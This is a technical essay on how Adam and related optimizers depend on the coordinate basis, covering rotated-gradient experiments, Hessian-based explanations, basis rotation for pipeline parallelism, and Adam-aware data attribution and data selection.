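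Rotating the axes of the residual stream rotates the embedding, the LM head and nearly every matrix between them. The rotation leaves training unchanged only if every optimizer involved is equivariant to the rotation of the weights it updates. A run that uses Muon on the inner matrices and Adam on the embedding therefore depends on the stream's native axes, even though most of its weights follow an equivariant rule. The biases that Adam trains in Muon and SOAP runs can have the same effect, since rotating a layer's output axes also rotates its bias vector.

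A transformer's feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes what the network computes. In general, only permuting them leaves the computation unchanged, and permutations don't affect how Adam trains the network. Adam breaks continuous symmetries, such as rotations of the residual stream and the rotations that query and key matrices share in attention.

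Lau and Su propose to close the gap by dividing each row of the embedding's update by its length. This rule passes the test for token permutations and for rotations of the stream. In their training runs, it lowered the final loss compared with AdamW, modestly in a model of about 0.6 billion parameters and more clearly in one of about 1 billion. Gong and colleagues apply ARO to every matrix, including embeddings. A newer run may therefore not follow the usual division, which can be checked in its training configuration.

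The storage format can affect which update rule applies to a weight. *Beyond Adam* (2026), which trains models of the forces between atoms, uses a library that stores some weight matrices as flat lists. Muon can't act on a list, so the code has to rebuild the matrices, apply the update and flatten the result. A script that assigns optimizers by checking whether a parameter has two dimensions would send those weights to Adam.

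## Measuring how much the basis matters by training in rotated coordinates

Adam fails the rotation test for nearly every rotation, but the test does not measure how much the choice of axes matters in practice, because two runs can take different paths and still reach a low loss equally fast. To measure the effect on speed, researchers train the same network twice on the same data, once with Adam working along the native axes and once along randomly chosen ones.

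### Running Adam along other axes

Rewriting a transformer in new coordinates would be awkward, because its code expects ordinary weight matrices. Maes and colleagues leave the network alone and rotate only the gradients that go into Adam. Each training step has five parts:

1. Run the network forwards and backwards as usual to get the gradient $g_t$.
2. Rotate the gradient to $\tilde g_t = R\,g_t$.
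3. Let Adam update its running averages with $\tilde g_t$ and compute a step $\tilde\Delta_t$.
4. Rotate the step back to $\Delta_t = R^\top \tilde\Delta_t$.
5. Add $\Delta_t$ to the weights.

This produces the same networks as running Adam on the rotated loss $f^{(R)}$ starting from $Rw_0$, because the gradient of $f^{(R)}$ at $Rw_t$ is $R\,g_t$.

The matrix $R$ stays the same throughout a run. For GPT-2 with 124 million weights, a full $R$ would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store. Maes and colleagues therefore shuffle the gradient entries with a random permutation, cut the shuffled list into blocks of 768, and multiply every block by the same random 768 by 768 rotation. This is still an exact rotation, but storing it takes only about 590,000 numbers plus the permutation.

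Each new axis mixes only 768 of the 124 million weights, but these come from random places in the network. To check that this is enough, Maes and colleagues varied the block size and found that Adam's performance stopped getting worse once blocks reached a size well below 768. Xie and colleagues instead combined random permutations with rotations of both sides of each weight matrix.

Rounding errors could also make a rotated run look better or worse than it is. Gradient descent is a useful check because it is equivariant under rotation, so any difference between its rotated and unrotated runs must come from rounding. In the GPT-2 setup of Maes and colleagues, gradient descent trained identically with and without a global rotation. When they turned on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the rotated run did slightly better. They therefore left FlashAttention off in the main experiments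 and applied the rotations in single precision.

### How much random axes slow training

Maes and colleagues varied which weights the rotation mixes. A global rotation mixes weights across the whole network, and a layer-wise rotation mixes only weights within the same layer. An output-wise rotation mixes only the weights that lead into the same output neuron, which form one row of the weight matrix. An input-wise rotation mixes only the weights that leave the same input neuron, which form one column.

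A global rotation slowed the training of GPT-2 on web text by 16%. It slowed a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify images, by 96%, so training took nearly twice as long. Layer-wise rotations did less harm than global ones, and input-wise rotations did less still. Output-wise rotations did no harm, and GPT-2 trained slightly better with them. None of the rotations did much harm to ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Maes and colleagues suggest that this may be why Adam has had a smaller advantage over gradient descent on convolutional networks.

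The first version of the paper appeared in October 2024. Maes and colleagues published a later version at NeurIPS in 2025, with Zhang as first author. It has the same two slowdown figures but a new explanation for them, the orthogonality of the updates. The large runs were too expensive to repeat with other random seeds, so the 16% has no error bar. I trust the ordering of the rotations more than the exact percentages.

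Changing $\beta_2$ or the learning rate did not close the gap between ordinary and rotated Adam, though only a few values were tried. Maes and colleagues tried two other values of $\beta_2$ for GPT-2, and both made the rotated run worse. Xie and colleagues, who also trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, varied the peak learning rate. Tripling it from 0.0006 to 0.0018 improved ordinary Adam but made rotated Adam worse, and halving it made both worse.

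Xie and colleagues also compared both runs with scalar-Adam, which uses a single second moment for all weights. Adam along the native axes trained fastest, followed by scalar-Adam and then rotated Adam. Giving every weight its own step size therefore helps only along suitable axes, and along random ones it slowed training compared with sharing one step size.

These results all concern training speed and don't show which structures a network has built by the time it reaches a given loss. Adam is not equivariant to output-wise rotations, so a run with such a rotation generally follows a different path, even though it trains just as fast. Matching loss curves are therefore not evidence that two networks are the same. Comparing what the networks learn requires other experiments, such as training copies that differ by a gauge rotation or rotating a transformer's residual stream.

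### Which layers depend on their axes

Maes and colleagues also applied the layer-wise rotation to one type of GPT-2 layer at a time. The harm was small for most types, larger for the value matrices in attention, which determine what information a token passes on to others, and largest for the embedding.

They suspect that the embedding is sensitive to rotation because some tokens are much more common than others. Suppose a common token's weight has gradient 1 and a rare token's weight has gradient 0.01. Along the native axes, a sign step moves both by the same amount. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is $(0.71, -0.70)$, so the sign step is $(1, -1)$. In the native axes, that step is $(1.41, 0)$, so the rare token's weight doesn't move.

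An output-wise rotation of the embedding mixes weights only within each token's embedding, so it shouldn't have this effect, and Maes and colleagues found no noticeable harm from it. But limiting the rotation to output-wise did not help with the value matrices, so token frequency can't be the whole explanation.

Rotation also tends to even out the second moments, because a coordinate that mixes hundreds of random gradient entries has an average square close to the average square of all those entries. In GPT-2, the second moments were more alike after training with a global rotation than after ordinary training, so Adam gave the weights more similar step sizes. Maes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of adaptivity.

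That explanation seems incomplete to me. If all second moments became equal, rotated Adam would turn into scalar-Adam, but Xie and colleagues found it slower than scalar-Adam. A sign step suggests another possible problem. Along random axes in a high-dimensional space, the gradient's entries roughly follow a bell curve, so the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The component of the step perpendicular to the gradient, about 0.60 of the step's length, points in an essentially random direction, where it does nothing to lower the loss and may run into steep curvature.

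### Axes that are better than the native ones

The native axes are better than random ones, but they aren't the best available. Maes and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$ of each layer's gradient every 250 steps and ran Adam on $U^\top G V$ in between. GPT-2 trained clearly better this way than along its native axes, even though their pseudocode doesn't convert Adam's running averages when the axes change. As a result, Adam applies some old momentum along the wrong axes for about ten steps after each change.

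Any explanation of why Adam works better in some bases than others should therefore account for at least three facts about GPT-2: random global rotations slow training, output-wise rotations do no harm, and rotating into the gradient's singular directions helps.

### Largest gradient entries

Some convergence proofs for Adam assume that no entry of a gradient exceeds a bound $C$. A smaller $C$ gives a better guarantee, and $C$ depends on the axes, so $C$ could in principle explain why some axes are better. Maes and colleagues estimated $C$ by taking the largest gradient entry over 1,000 batches at the end of training.

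A random rotation reduced the largest entry considerably. This is expected because mixing many entries spreads out the peaks, just as $(3, 1)$ became $(2.83, -1.41)$. The bound therefore predicts that random axes speed up training, but they actually slow it down.

### Curvature within and between neurons

The curvature of the loss is a better candidate. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient entry for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. A small step along an eigenvector of $H$ changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. If the eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, $H$ is diagonal, and Adam can in principle give each eigenvector direction its own suitable step size.

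Researchers often assume that the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that only weights in the same block, such as those of the same neuron, affect each other's gradients. Consistent with this, Maes and colleagues found much larger Hessian entries in GPT-2 between weights that lead into the same output neuron than between other weights. Global rotations destroy this structure, but output-wise rotations preserve it, as does rotating into the gradient's singular directions. The structure alone therefore doesn't explain why the singular directions are better than the native axes.

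The small entries outside the blocks also matter because there are so many of them. Maes and colleagues calculated how much each group of weights contributes to the change in a gradient entry when all weights move a little.

| Weights that move | Random direction | Direction of Adam's update |
|---|---|---|
| Same output neuron | $2.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-4.60 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Rest of the same layer | $-8.71 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.30 \times 10^{-8}$ |
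| Other layers | $1.48 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.02 \times 10^{-7}$ |

When the weights move in a random direction, other layers contribute about five times as much to the change in a weight's gradient as the weight's own neuron does. When the weights move in the direction of an actual update, other layers contribute over 400 times as much. A theory that sets the entries outside the blocks to zero would therefore leave out most of what changes the gradient during training.

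### The sum of absolute Hessian entries

Xie and colleagues start from how signGD moves. Each step changes every weight by $\eta$, so it is natural to measure distance by the largest coordinate, $\lVert x \rVert_\infty$. They call a loss $H_\infty$-smooth in this norm if

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) \rVert_1 \le H_\infty \lVert x - y \rVert_\infty$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. A small $H_\infty$ means that the gradient stays nearly the same even when all weights move at once. To first order, a signGD step lowers the loss by $\eta \lVert g_t \rVert_1$, and curvature can take back at most $H_\infty \eta^2/2$:

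$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f(w_t) - \eta \lVert g_t \rVert_1 + \tfrac12 H_\infty \eta^2$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps and choosing the best $\eta$ gives

$$\min_{t} \lVert g_t \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2 H_\infty\,(f(w_0) - \min f)}{T}}$$

So the guarantee is better when $H_\infty$ is smaller. Xie and colleagues prove a related result for Adam without gradient averaging ($\beta_1 = 0$).

$H_\infty$ is hard to measure in a large network, so they use the sum of the absolute values of all Hessian entries, which is at least as large. This sum depends strongly on the axes. If a loss in two dimensions has curvature 4 along one axis and none along the other, the sum is 4. Rotating the loss by 45 degrees gives all four entries an absolute value of 2, so the sum becomes 8. In $d$ dimensions, if the loss curves only along one axis, rotating that direction to lie evenly across all the axes multiplies the sum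 by $d$. For scalar-Adam, the corresponding quantity is $d$ times the largest curvature, which no rotation changes.

For GPT-2, Xie and colleagues estimated these quantities at 2.35 for Adam, 4.24 for scalar-Adam and 14.37 for rotated Adam, and the optimizers with lower values trained faster. The sixfold gap between Adam and rotated Adam doesn't predict a sixfold difference in training steps, because the guarantee is only an upper bound and it measures the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which also depends on the axes.

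They also tested the idea on a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights. The loss had curvature 1 in eleven directions and was much flatter in the rest. They rotated it by increasing amounts, and for each rotation they tuned the learning rate and trained for 100 steps.

| Axes | Sum of absolute Hessian entries per weight | Final loss, signGD | Final loss, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 0.00002 |
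| Smallest rotation | 0.083 | 0.00314 | 0.00066 |
| Second smallest | 0.507 | 0.00567 | 0.00134 |
| Second largest | 1.237 | 0.00751 | 0.00183 |
| Largest rotation | 2.599 | 0.00978 | 0.00254 |

The final loss rises with the sum in both columns. Even the smallest rotation made Adam's final loss about 30 times higher, so a basis can be bad for Adam without being random.

The prediction holds less well for the comparison with scalar-Adam. Scalar-Adam's quantity is 1 per weight here, so Adam should lose its advantage once the sum exceeds 1. Without running averages, scalar-Adam reached a loss of 0.00887, and signGD did worse only at the largest rotation. With the usual averages, scalar-Adam reached 0.00405, and Adam did better at every rotation. The second result doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover gradient averaging, but people do use it when they train networks.

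The sum is also a poor guide to how large the effect will be in another network. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 20 epochs on small images. The sum was 0.0036 for Adam and 0.987 for rotated Adam, about 270 times as large, but the final training loss was only 35% higher. In GPT-2, a much smaller increase in the sum went with a clear slowdown. (The ResNet-18 runs were short on purpose, to compare speed. This may be why rotation did more visible harm there than in the ResNet-50 runs of Maes and colleagues.)

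Maes and colleagues checked the sum against their GPT-2 rotation experiments. As expected, it rose under global rotations and fell in the gradient's singular directions. It did not track the slight improvement in training under output-wise rotations, but this explanation still fits the results best of the three older ones.

### Updates with equal singular values

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Maes and colleagues propose that good axes are those in which Adam's update to each weight matrix has nearly equal singular values. They measure how unequal the values are by the coefficient of variation, their standard deviation divided by their mean, which is 0 when all the values are equal.

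For a gradient matrix with diagonal $(3, 1)$, signGD's step in the native coordinates has diagonal $(1, 1)$, and the coefficient of variation of these two entries is 0. If the axes of the two diagonal entries are rotated by 45 degrees, the step has diagonal $(1.41, 0)$ when written in the native coordinates, and the coefficient of variation is 1. This step changes the weight matrix in only one singular direction.

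For each type of rotation, Maes and colleagues resumed GPT-2 training from a checkpoint and measured the updates for 500 steps. Updates were most even in the gradient's singular directions and least even under global rotations. Under output-wise rotations, they were about as even as in the native axes. This order matches the order of training speeds, and four other measures of evenness gave similar results. In the singular directions, the coefficient of variation also dropped each time they recomputed the axes, as expected if the axes go out of date between recomputations.

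I think this is the most promising explanation, but the evidence is still a correlation across a handful of rotations in one model. Part of the match is also expected by construction, because without running averages, Adam along newly computed singular directions takes the same step as Muon, so the singular values should be nearly equal right after each recomputation. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why updates with nearly equal singular values should make training faster.

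### Choosing the axes on purpose

Optimizers such as SOAP already use axes derived from the gradients. Gong and colleagues tested how much such axes contribute by training a GPT-2 with 124 million weights with each of four base update rules, including Adam and the sign function. They gave all updates the same typical size, so only their directions differed. Rotating into estimated singular directions improved every base rule, and their own choice of axes, ARO, improved them further.

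Much of ARO's advantage over singular directions came from numerical stability. Gong and colleagues normally compute the rotations with a fast method that works badly for singular directions. When they switched to a slower standard method, ARO's lead shrank to about 0.02 in loss for the sign function and 0.003 for Adam. For Adam, the gradient's singular directions seem nearly as good as the best axes found so far.

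The choice of axes matters more when gradients are out of date. Large models don't fit on one device, so pipeline parallelism splits their layers into consecutive stages on separate devices. Synchronizing the stages before every update leaves devices idle, but without synchronization each stage applies gradients computed with older weights. With $K$ stages, the gradient at stage $k$ is $K - k$ updates old, so the first of 32 stages uses gradients that are 31 updates old.

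Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, found that splitting the same model into more pipeline stages slowed its convergence by up to 5.81 times. They attribute the slowdown to a mismatch between Adam's axes and the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which tends to make Adam overshoot back and forth along the steepest direction. If the right direction reverses at every step, a gradient that is one step late points exactly the wrong way. On a smooth path, a late gradient does much less harm because its direction is still roughly correct.

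Their convergence bound for Adam without gradient averaging expresses the same idea. Its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 + d\tau)\,C}{T}}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $C$ is a smoothness constant that corresponds locally to the sum of absolute Hessian entries. The delay multiplies $C$, so it costs more along bad axes. Without delay, the bound reduces to the one of Xie and colleagues. For a real network, the factor $d\tau$ is so large that only the form of the bound is informative.

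As a remedy, Jung and colleagues run Adam along the eigenvectors of the averaged $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, as SOAP does, and refresh these axes every 10 steps. On a transformer with 95 million weights, they compared how many steps each method took to reach a fixed loss with 32 stages and with one. The best earlier method, which adjusts each stage's learning rate to its delay, needed 4.24 times as many steps with 32 stages as with one, while basis rotation needed 1.27 times as many. This ratio measures resistance to delay, because comparing each method with itself cancels out the general advantage of better axes.

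Estimating the axes with less compute gave slowdowns between 1.66 and 2.55, and more accurate estimates consistently did better. Rotation also reduced the sum of absolute Hessian entries per weight from 0.54 to 0.12 and damped the oscillations along the steepest direction. These results are fairly good evidence that the axes, rather than some other feature of the method, are responsible.

The advantage grew with model size. With 24 stages, basis rotation needed 62.4% fewer steps than the best earlier method for a model with 0.1 billion weights and 76.8% fewer for one with 1 billion. For a model with 3 billion weights, it needed 81.7% fewer. Computing the axes takes time, so the reduction in GPU hours was smaller, at 54.3% in the comparison Jung and colleagues report.

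They then moved some of that computation to the early stages, where gradients are oldest, without increasing the total. Refreshing the axes more often there sped up convergence by another 29.2%, while favouring the late stages made convergence slower than refreshing all stages equally often.

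## Predicting what a single update does to other inputs

Training a network on one batch also changes its loss on other inputs. Under gradient descent, the change on another input can be predicted from the gradient of the batch loss and the gradient of the loss on that input. The same calculation can give the wrong sign for Adam, because the prediction has to use the step the optimizer actually takes, and Adam's step depends on the coordinate basis.

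### The first-order forecast

Let $g$ be the gradient on the training batch and $g'$ the gradient of the loss $\ell'$ on some other input, both at the current weights. If the optimizer changes the weights by $\Delta$, then

$$\ell'(w + \Delta) - \ell'(w) = g' \cdot \Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H' \Delta + \dots$$

where $H'$ is the Hessian of $\ell'$. The first-order forecast keeps only $g' \cdot \Delta$. Inserting the steps of three optimizers gives

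$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient descent:} \quad & -\eta\; g' \cdot g \\
\text{signGD:} \quad & -\eta\; g' \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g) \\
\text{Adam:} \quad & -\eta\; g' \cdot \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}
\end{aligned}
$$

AdamW's weight decay adds $-\eta\lambda\, g' \cdot w$, which is the same for every batch.

The neglected term grows with the square of the learning rate. For a signGD step, it is at most $\tfrac12\eta^2$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $H'$. Xie and colleagues used the same sum to explain Adam's speed.

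If the training gradient is $(3, 1)$, as in the earlier examples, and the other input has gradient $(1, -2)$, then slightly decreasing the first weight lowers the loss on both inputs. Slightly decreasing the second weight lowers the loss on the training input but raises it on the other.

| Update rule | Direction of the step, before the minus sign | Change in the other input's loss |
|---|---|---|
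| Gradient descent, any axes | $(3, 1)$ | $-1\,\eta$ |
| signGD, native axes | $(1, 1)$ | $+1\,\eta$ |
| signGD, axes turned by 30 degrees | $(1.37, -0.37)$ | $-2.10\,\eta$ |
| signGD, axes turned by 45 degrees | $(1.41, 0)$ | $-1.41\,\eta$ |

Only signGD along the native axes raises the loss on the other input. Gradient descent gives the same prediction in every basis because rotations preserve dot products. If $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$ are the diagonals of two 2 by 2 gradient matrices, Muon's first step also raises the loss on the other input by $\eta$. Rotating the rows and columns does not change this increase.

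After the first step, the forecast for Adam depends on earlier gradients through $s_i = \sqrt{\hat v_i}$. Without momentum, the forecast is $-\eta\,(3/s_1 - 2/s_2)$, so the other loss should rise if $s_1$ is more than 1.5 times $s_2$. On the first step, $s$ is $(3, 1)$, so the ratio is 3 and the loss should rise.

The same calculation shows when Adam can reverse a gradient descent forecast. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by $s_i$ changes the size of each product $g_i g'_i$ but never its sign. Let $A$ be the sum of the positive products and $B$ the total size of the negative ones, with $A > B$. Adam can reverse the forecast only if its largest divisor is more than $A/B$ times its smallest. If every product is positive, Adam can't reverse the forecast.

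The forecast for SignGD also depends on which of the two inputs the network trains on. Training on the second input, whose gradient is $(1, -2)$, takes a step along $(1, -1)$ and lowers the first input's loss by $2\eta$, whereas training on the first raises the second's loss. Under gradient descent, training on either input lowers the other's loss by $\eta$.

### Kernels built from gradient signs

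Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the signGD forecast to describe short fine-tuning runs with Adam. They started from an existing theory of gradient descent, which compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel, where $f$ is the network's output, not its loss. If the gradients of $f$ barely change during training, one can compute the kernel once, before training, and use it to predict every later step. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which fits the data with a weighted sum of these similarities.

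For signGD, Malladi and colleagues replaced the gradient of the training input with its signs:

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$$

Let $\chi$ be the rate at which the training loss changes with the output. When the network trains on $x'$ alone, its output on $x$ changes by about $-\eta\,\chi\,K(x, x')$ under gradient descent and by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi)\,K_{\text{sign}}(x, x')$ under signGD. An example the model already gets nearly right has a small $\chi$, so it hardly affects other outputs under gradient descent, but under signGD it can affect them as much as an example the model gets badly wrong.

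Regression with an asymmetric kernel is awkward, so Malladi and colleagues also used a symmetric version that takes the signs of both output gradients. This version no longer describes what one signGD step does. For example, if the output gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, the ordinary kernel is 1, the one-sided sign kernel, which takes the signs of only the first gradient, is $-1$, and the two-sided kernel is 0.

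Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 14 language tasks often behaved like kernel regression when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. They restricted the sign kernel to early training with a small learning rate, where the weights move so little that Adam averages nearly identical gradients. They also cite a proof that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

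Newer methods use Adam's stored averages instead of treating its step as the sign of the gradient. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced one such method, LESS, in 2024 to choose fine-tuning data. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), LESS compares the gradient on a target example with the update Adam would make for a training example, including momentum and the second moment. It repeats this at several checkpoints (saved states of the same run) and sums the results, weighted by the learning rate.

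### One example's share of an Adam step

Data attribution means estimating how much each example in a batch contributed to a change. In gradient descent, the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients and the step is linear in it, so the examples' predicted contributions add up to the predicted change for the batch.

Under signGD, the effects of individual examples don't add up to the effect of the batch. Suppose a batch contains two examples, $a$ with gradient $(3, 1)$ and $b$ with gradient $(-1, -3)$. Their average is $(1, -1)$, so gradient descent and signGD both take the step $-\eta(1, -1)$, which lowers the loss of an input with gradient $(1, -2)$ by $3\eta$. Under gradient descent, $a$ accounts for $0.5\eta$ of this decrease and $b$ for $2.5\eta$. Under signGD, $a$ alone would raise the loss by $\eta$ and $b$ alone would lower it by $\eta$, so their separate effects sum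 to zero instead of a decrease of $3\eta$.

Removing one example at a time doesn't solve the problem. The full signGD update lowers the loss by $3\eta$. Without $a$, the update lowers it by only $\eta$, so $a$ seems to contribute a reduction of $2\eta$. Without $b$, the loss rises by $\eta$, so $b$ seems to contribute a reduction of $4\eta$. These two contributions add up to $6\eta$, twice the actual reduction.

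The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's effect over every order in which the examples can join the batch, so that the individual effects again add up to the batch's total effect. Adding $a$ first raises the loss by $\eta$, and adding it second lowers the loss by $2\eta$, so its value is a reduction of $0.5\eta$. The value of $b$ is a reduction of $2.5\eta$. These values happen to equal gradient descent's shares here, but in general they don't.

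Adam has a similar problem because each gradient also enters the second moment. The usual remedy is to treat $\hat v$ as fixed, which makes the step linear in the current gradient. We can check how good this is by differentiating Adam's step. Once the bias correction has faded, and with $\epsilon$ set to zero, a small change in one gradient entry changes that weight's step by $-\eta$ times

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt v} - \frac{(1-\beta_2)\, m\, g}{v^{3/2}}$$

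Treating the second moment as fixed drops the second term. For a weight with a steady gradient, $m = g = \sqrt v$ and the full expression equals $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)/\sqrt v$. With Adam's default settings that is $0.099/\sqrt v$, so the approximation of $0.1/\sqrt v$ is only 1% too large. Many language models are trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which makes the true value $0.05/\sqrt v$ and the approximation twice too large. The approximation is more accurate for weights with noisy gradients, because their $m$ is small compared with $\sqrt v$.

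Momentum also delays an example's effect. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient contributes 10% of its weight to the current step, 9% to the next and 8.1% to the one after. If the second moment hardly changes, a one-step forecast covers only 10% of the example's total contribution to the weight updates, and a ten-step forecast covers 65%.

All of these calculations need the averages from the step in question. A model's weights alone aren't enough, unless Adam starts from empty averages, in which case the first step is a sign step. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for data attribution, compute a separate Adam direction for each example $i$ from the stored averages $m$ and $v$:

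$$\Gamma_i = \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon}, \qquad m_i = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g_i, \qquad v_i = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g_i^2$$

This treats each example as if it were the whole batch. The term $\beta_1 m$ is the same for every example, so it shifts every forecast by the same amount if the second moment is fixed. This shift doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which examples seem helpful and which seem harmful.

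### Compressing gradients in the right order

Gradients of large models are too big to store for thousands of examples, so attribution methods compress them. They commonly multiply each gradient by a random matrix $S$ with far fewer rows than columns. This random projection roughly preserves dot products, which are all that a gradient descent forecast requires.

Projecting the Adam direction is not the same as computing an Adam direction from the projected gradient. In the worked example, turning the axes by 45 degrees loses no information and preserves every dot product exactly, but taking signs after the turn changes the forecast from $+1$ to $-1.41$. A random projection mixes coordinates in the same way. The safe order is to apply Adam's division to the full gradient, using the full second moment, and then project.

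Keeping a random subset of the coordinates avoids the problem, because Adam handles each coordinate separately. In one test, Liu, Zhou and colleagues averaged forecasts from ten such subsets. Increasing each subset from 512 to 8,192 coordinates per layer made the forecasts more accurate in all three models they tried, but took two to three times as much compute.

Another shortcut applies to linear layers. For one token, the gradient of the weight matrix is a column times a row, $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is $(\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$, which can be computed without building the matrices. Adam breaks this factorization because it scales every entry separately. Adafactor's scaling would preserve it, at least with its averages held fixed, because its second moment is also a column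 times a row.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shortcut by replacing Adam's division with a linear approximation around the previous second moment, which makes each example's forecast a dot product again. On GPT-2 with 124 million weights, training with this attribution method ran at 95% of normal speed, compared with 28% for a separate Adam calculation for each example.

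### Testing the forecast over one step

To test the forecast, Ding and colleagues took explicit Adam steps and measured how much the validation loss changed for each training example. The forecast that assumed Adam had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes, compared with 0.843 for one that assumed gradient descent. The Adam forecast's correlation stayed above 0.96 at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. The paper also gives correlations of 0.74 and 0.11 for the gradient descent forecast, so the size of the gap between the two forecasts is less certain than which one is better.

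Ding and colleagues then asked whether an example has the same value under both optimizers. They estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with gradient descent and once with Adam, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.058. Such estimates are noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation. Comparing two independent sets of estimates for Adam would show how much of the disagreement comes from the optimizer.

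In a more concrete test, Ding and colleagues rewrote a passage from a small language model's training data, then ranked about 1,000 training passages by their predicted effect on the rewritten version. A good method should rank the original passage near the top.

| Rewritten passage | Keyword search | Gradient descent forecast | Adam forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1.0 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
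| Paraphrase | 1.4 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 169.8 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic only | 328.4 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

The numbers are the average rank of the original. The Adam forecast did far better than the gradient descent forecast, but plain keyword search did better than both when the wording was close.

Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring examples and retrained, using Adam's scores for AdamW and gradient descent's scores for gradient descent. In both cases, this worked better than removing random examples. They concluded that scores don't transfer between optimizers, but they never tested one optimizer's scores when retraining with the other.

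### Following a change through later steps

Even a nearly exact one-step forecast can miss most of an example's effect, because later updates amplify, redirect or cancel it. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the full effect by leaving one example out of one update, repeating the rest of the run with the same batches, and recording the change in the final validation loss.

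Under gradient descent, each later step multiplies a small displacement of the weights by $I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. The forecast therefore has the product of these factors between the two gradients. For Adam, the forecast has to track displacements in the weights and in both running averages. Deng and colleagues call their version AdamW-influence. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates for each of four AdamW runs.

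| Network | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Forecast assuming gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
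| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimizer improves the forecast in every row, but forecasts over a long run at a high learning rate are still inaccurate because small errors from each step build up. AdamW-influence ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly when they were removed near the end of a run, even at the highest learning rate.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues later measured a correlation of 0.845 for AdamW-influence on GPT-2. Their run used 512 sequences in batches of 32, so it lasted only 16 updates. The result is good evidence about short fine-tuning runs but provides little evidence about pretraining.

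Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, examined how the delay arises. They started two runs from the same weights and averages, gave them different gradients for one update, and then fed them identical batches. In simple quadratic problems, they could change the weights, momentum, and second moment separately. The effect on the loss was largest after about 6 steps for a change to the weights, about 16 for the momentum, and about 26 for the second moment.

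They also constructed gradients whose immediate effects on the loss were equal to within rounding error but whose later effects differed. A one-step forecast can't distinguish such gradients, but a forecast that tracked the weights and both averages ranked their later effects almost perfectly.

In two small image networks, the full forecast had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 with the largest effect over the next 12 steps. The one-step effect, even when measured exactly, reached only 0.55 and 0.57.

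For Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, Liu and Li estimated the response by making very small changes and scaling up the result. The median correlations were between 0.71 and 0.83, and the sign of the largest effect was right in 65 of 72 cases. These results support treating small changes as linear over eight steps, but the method requires extra training runs, so it isn't a formula that takes little compute.

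Both studies used the actual later batches, which are unavailable when making a real prediction, so Liu and Li repeated the experiment with 32 random continuations. For gradients with equal immediate effects in the image networks, a forecast that kept reusing the current dynamics had correlations of 0.94 and 0.76 with the average later effect. In the quadratic problems, the forecast had no correlation with it. A smooth loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an effect can be forecast before seeing the later data.

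### Choosing training data

Data selection is the main practical use of these forecasts. A method scores each candidate example by how much training on it should lower the loss on a target task, then trains the model on the highest-scoring examples. Many earlier methods compute these scores from plain gradients, and *OPUS* (2026) points out that this implicitly assumes the model is trained with gradient descent. *OPUS* derives a score for Muon by linearizing Muon's next step.

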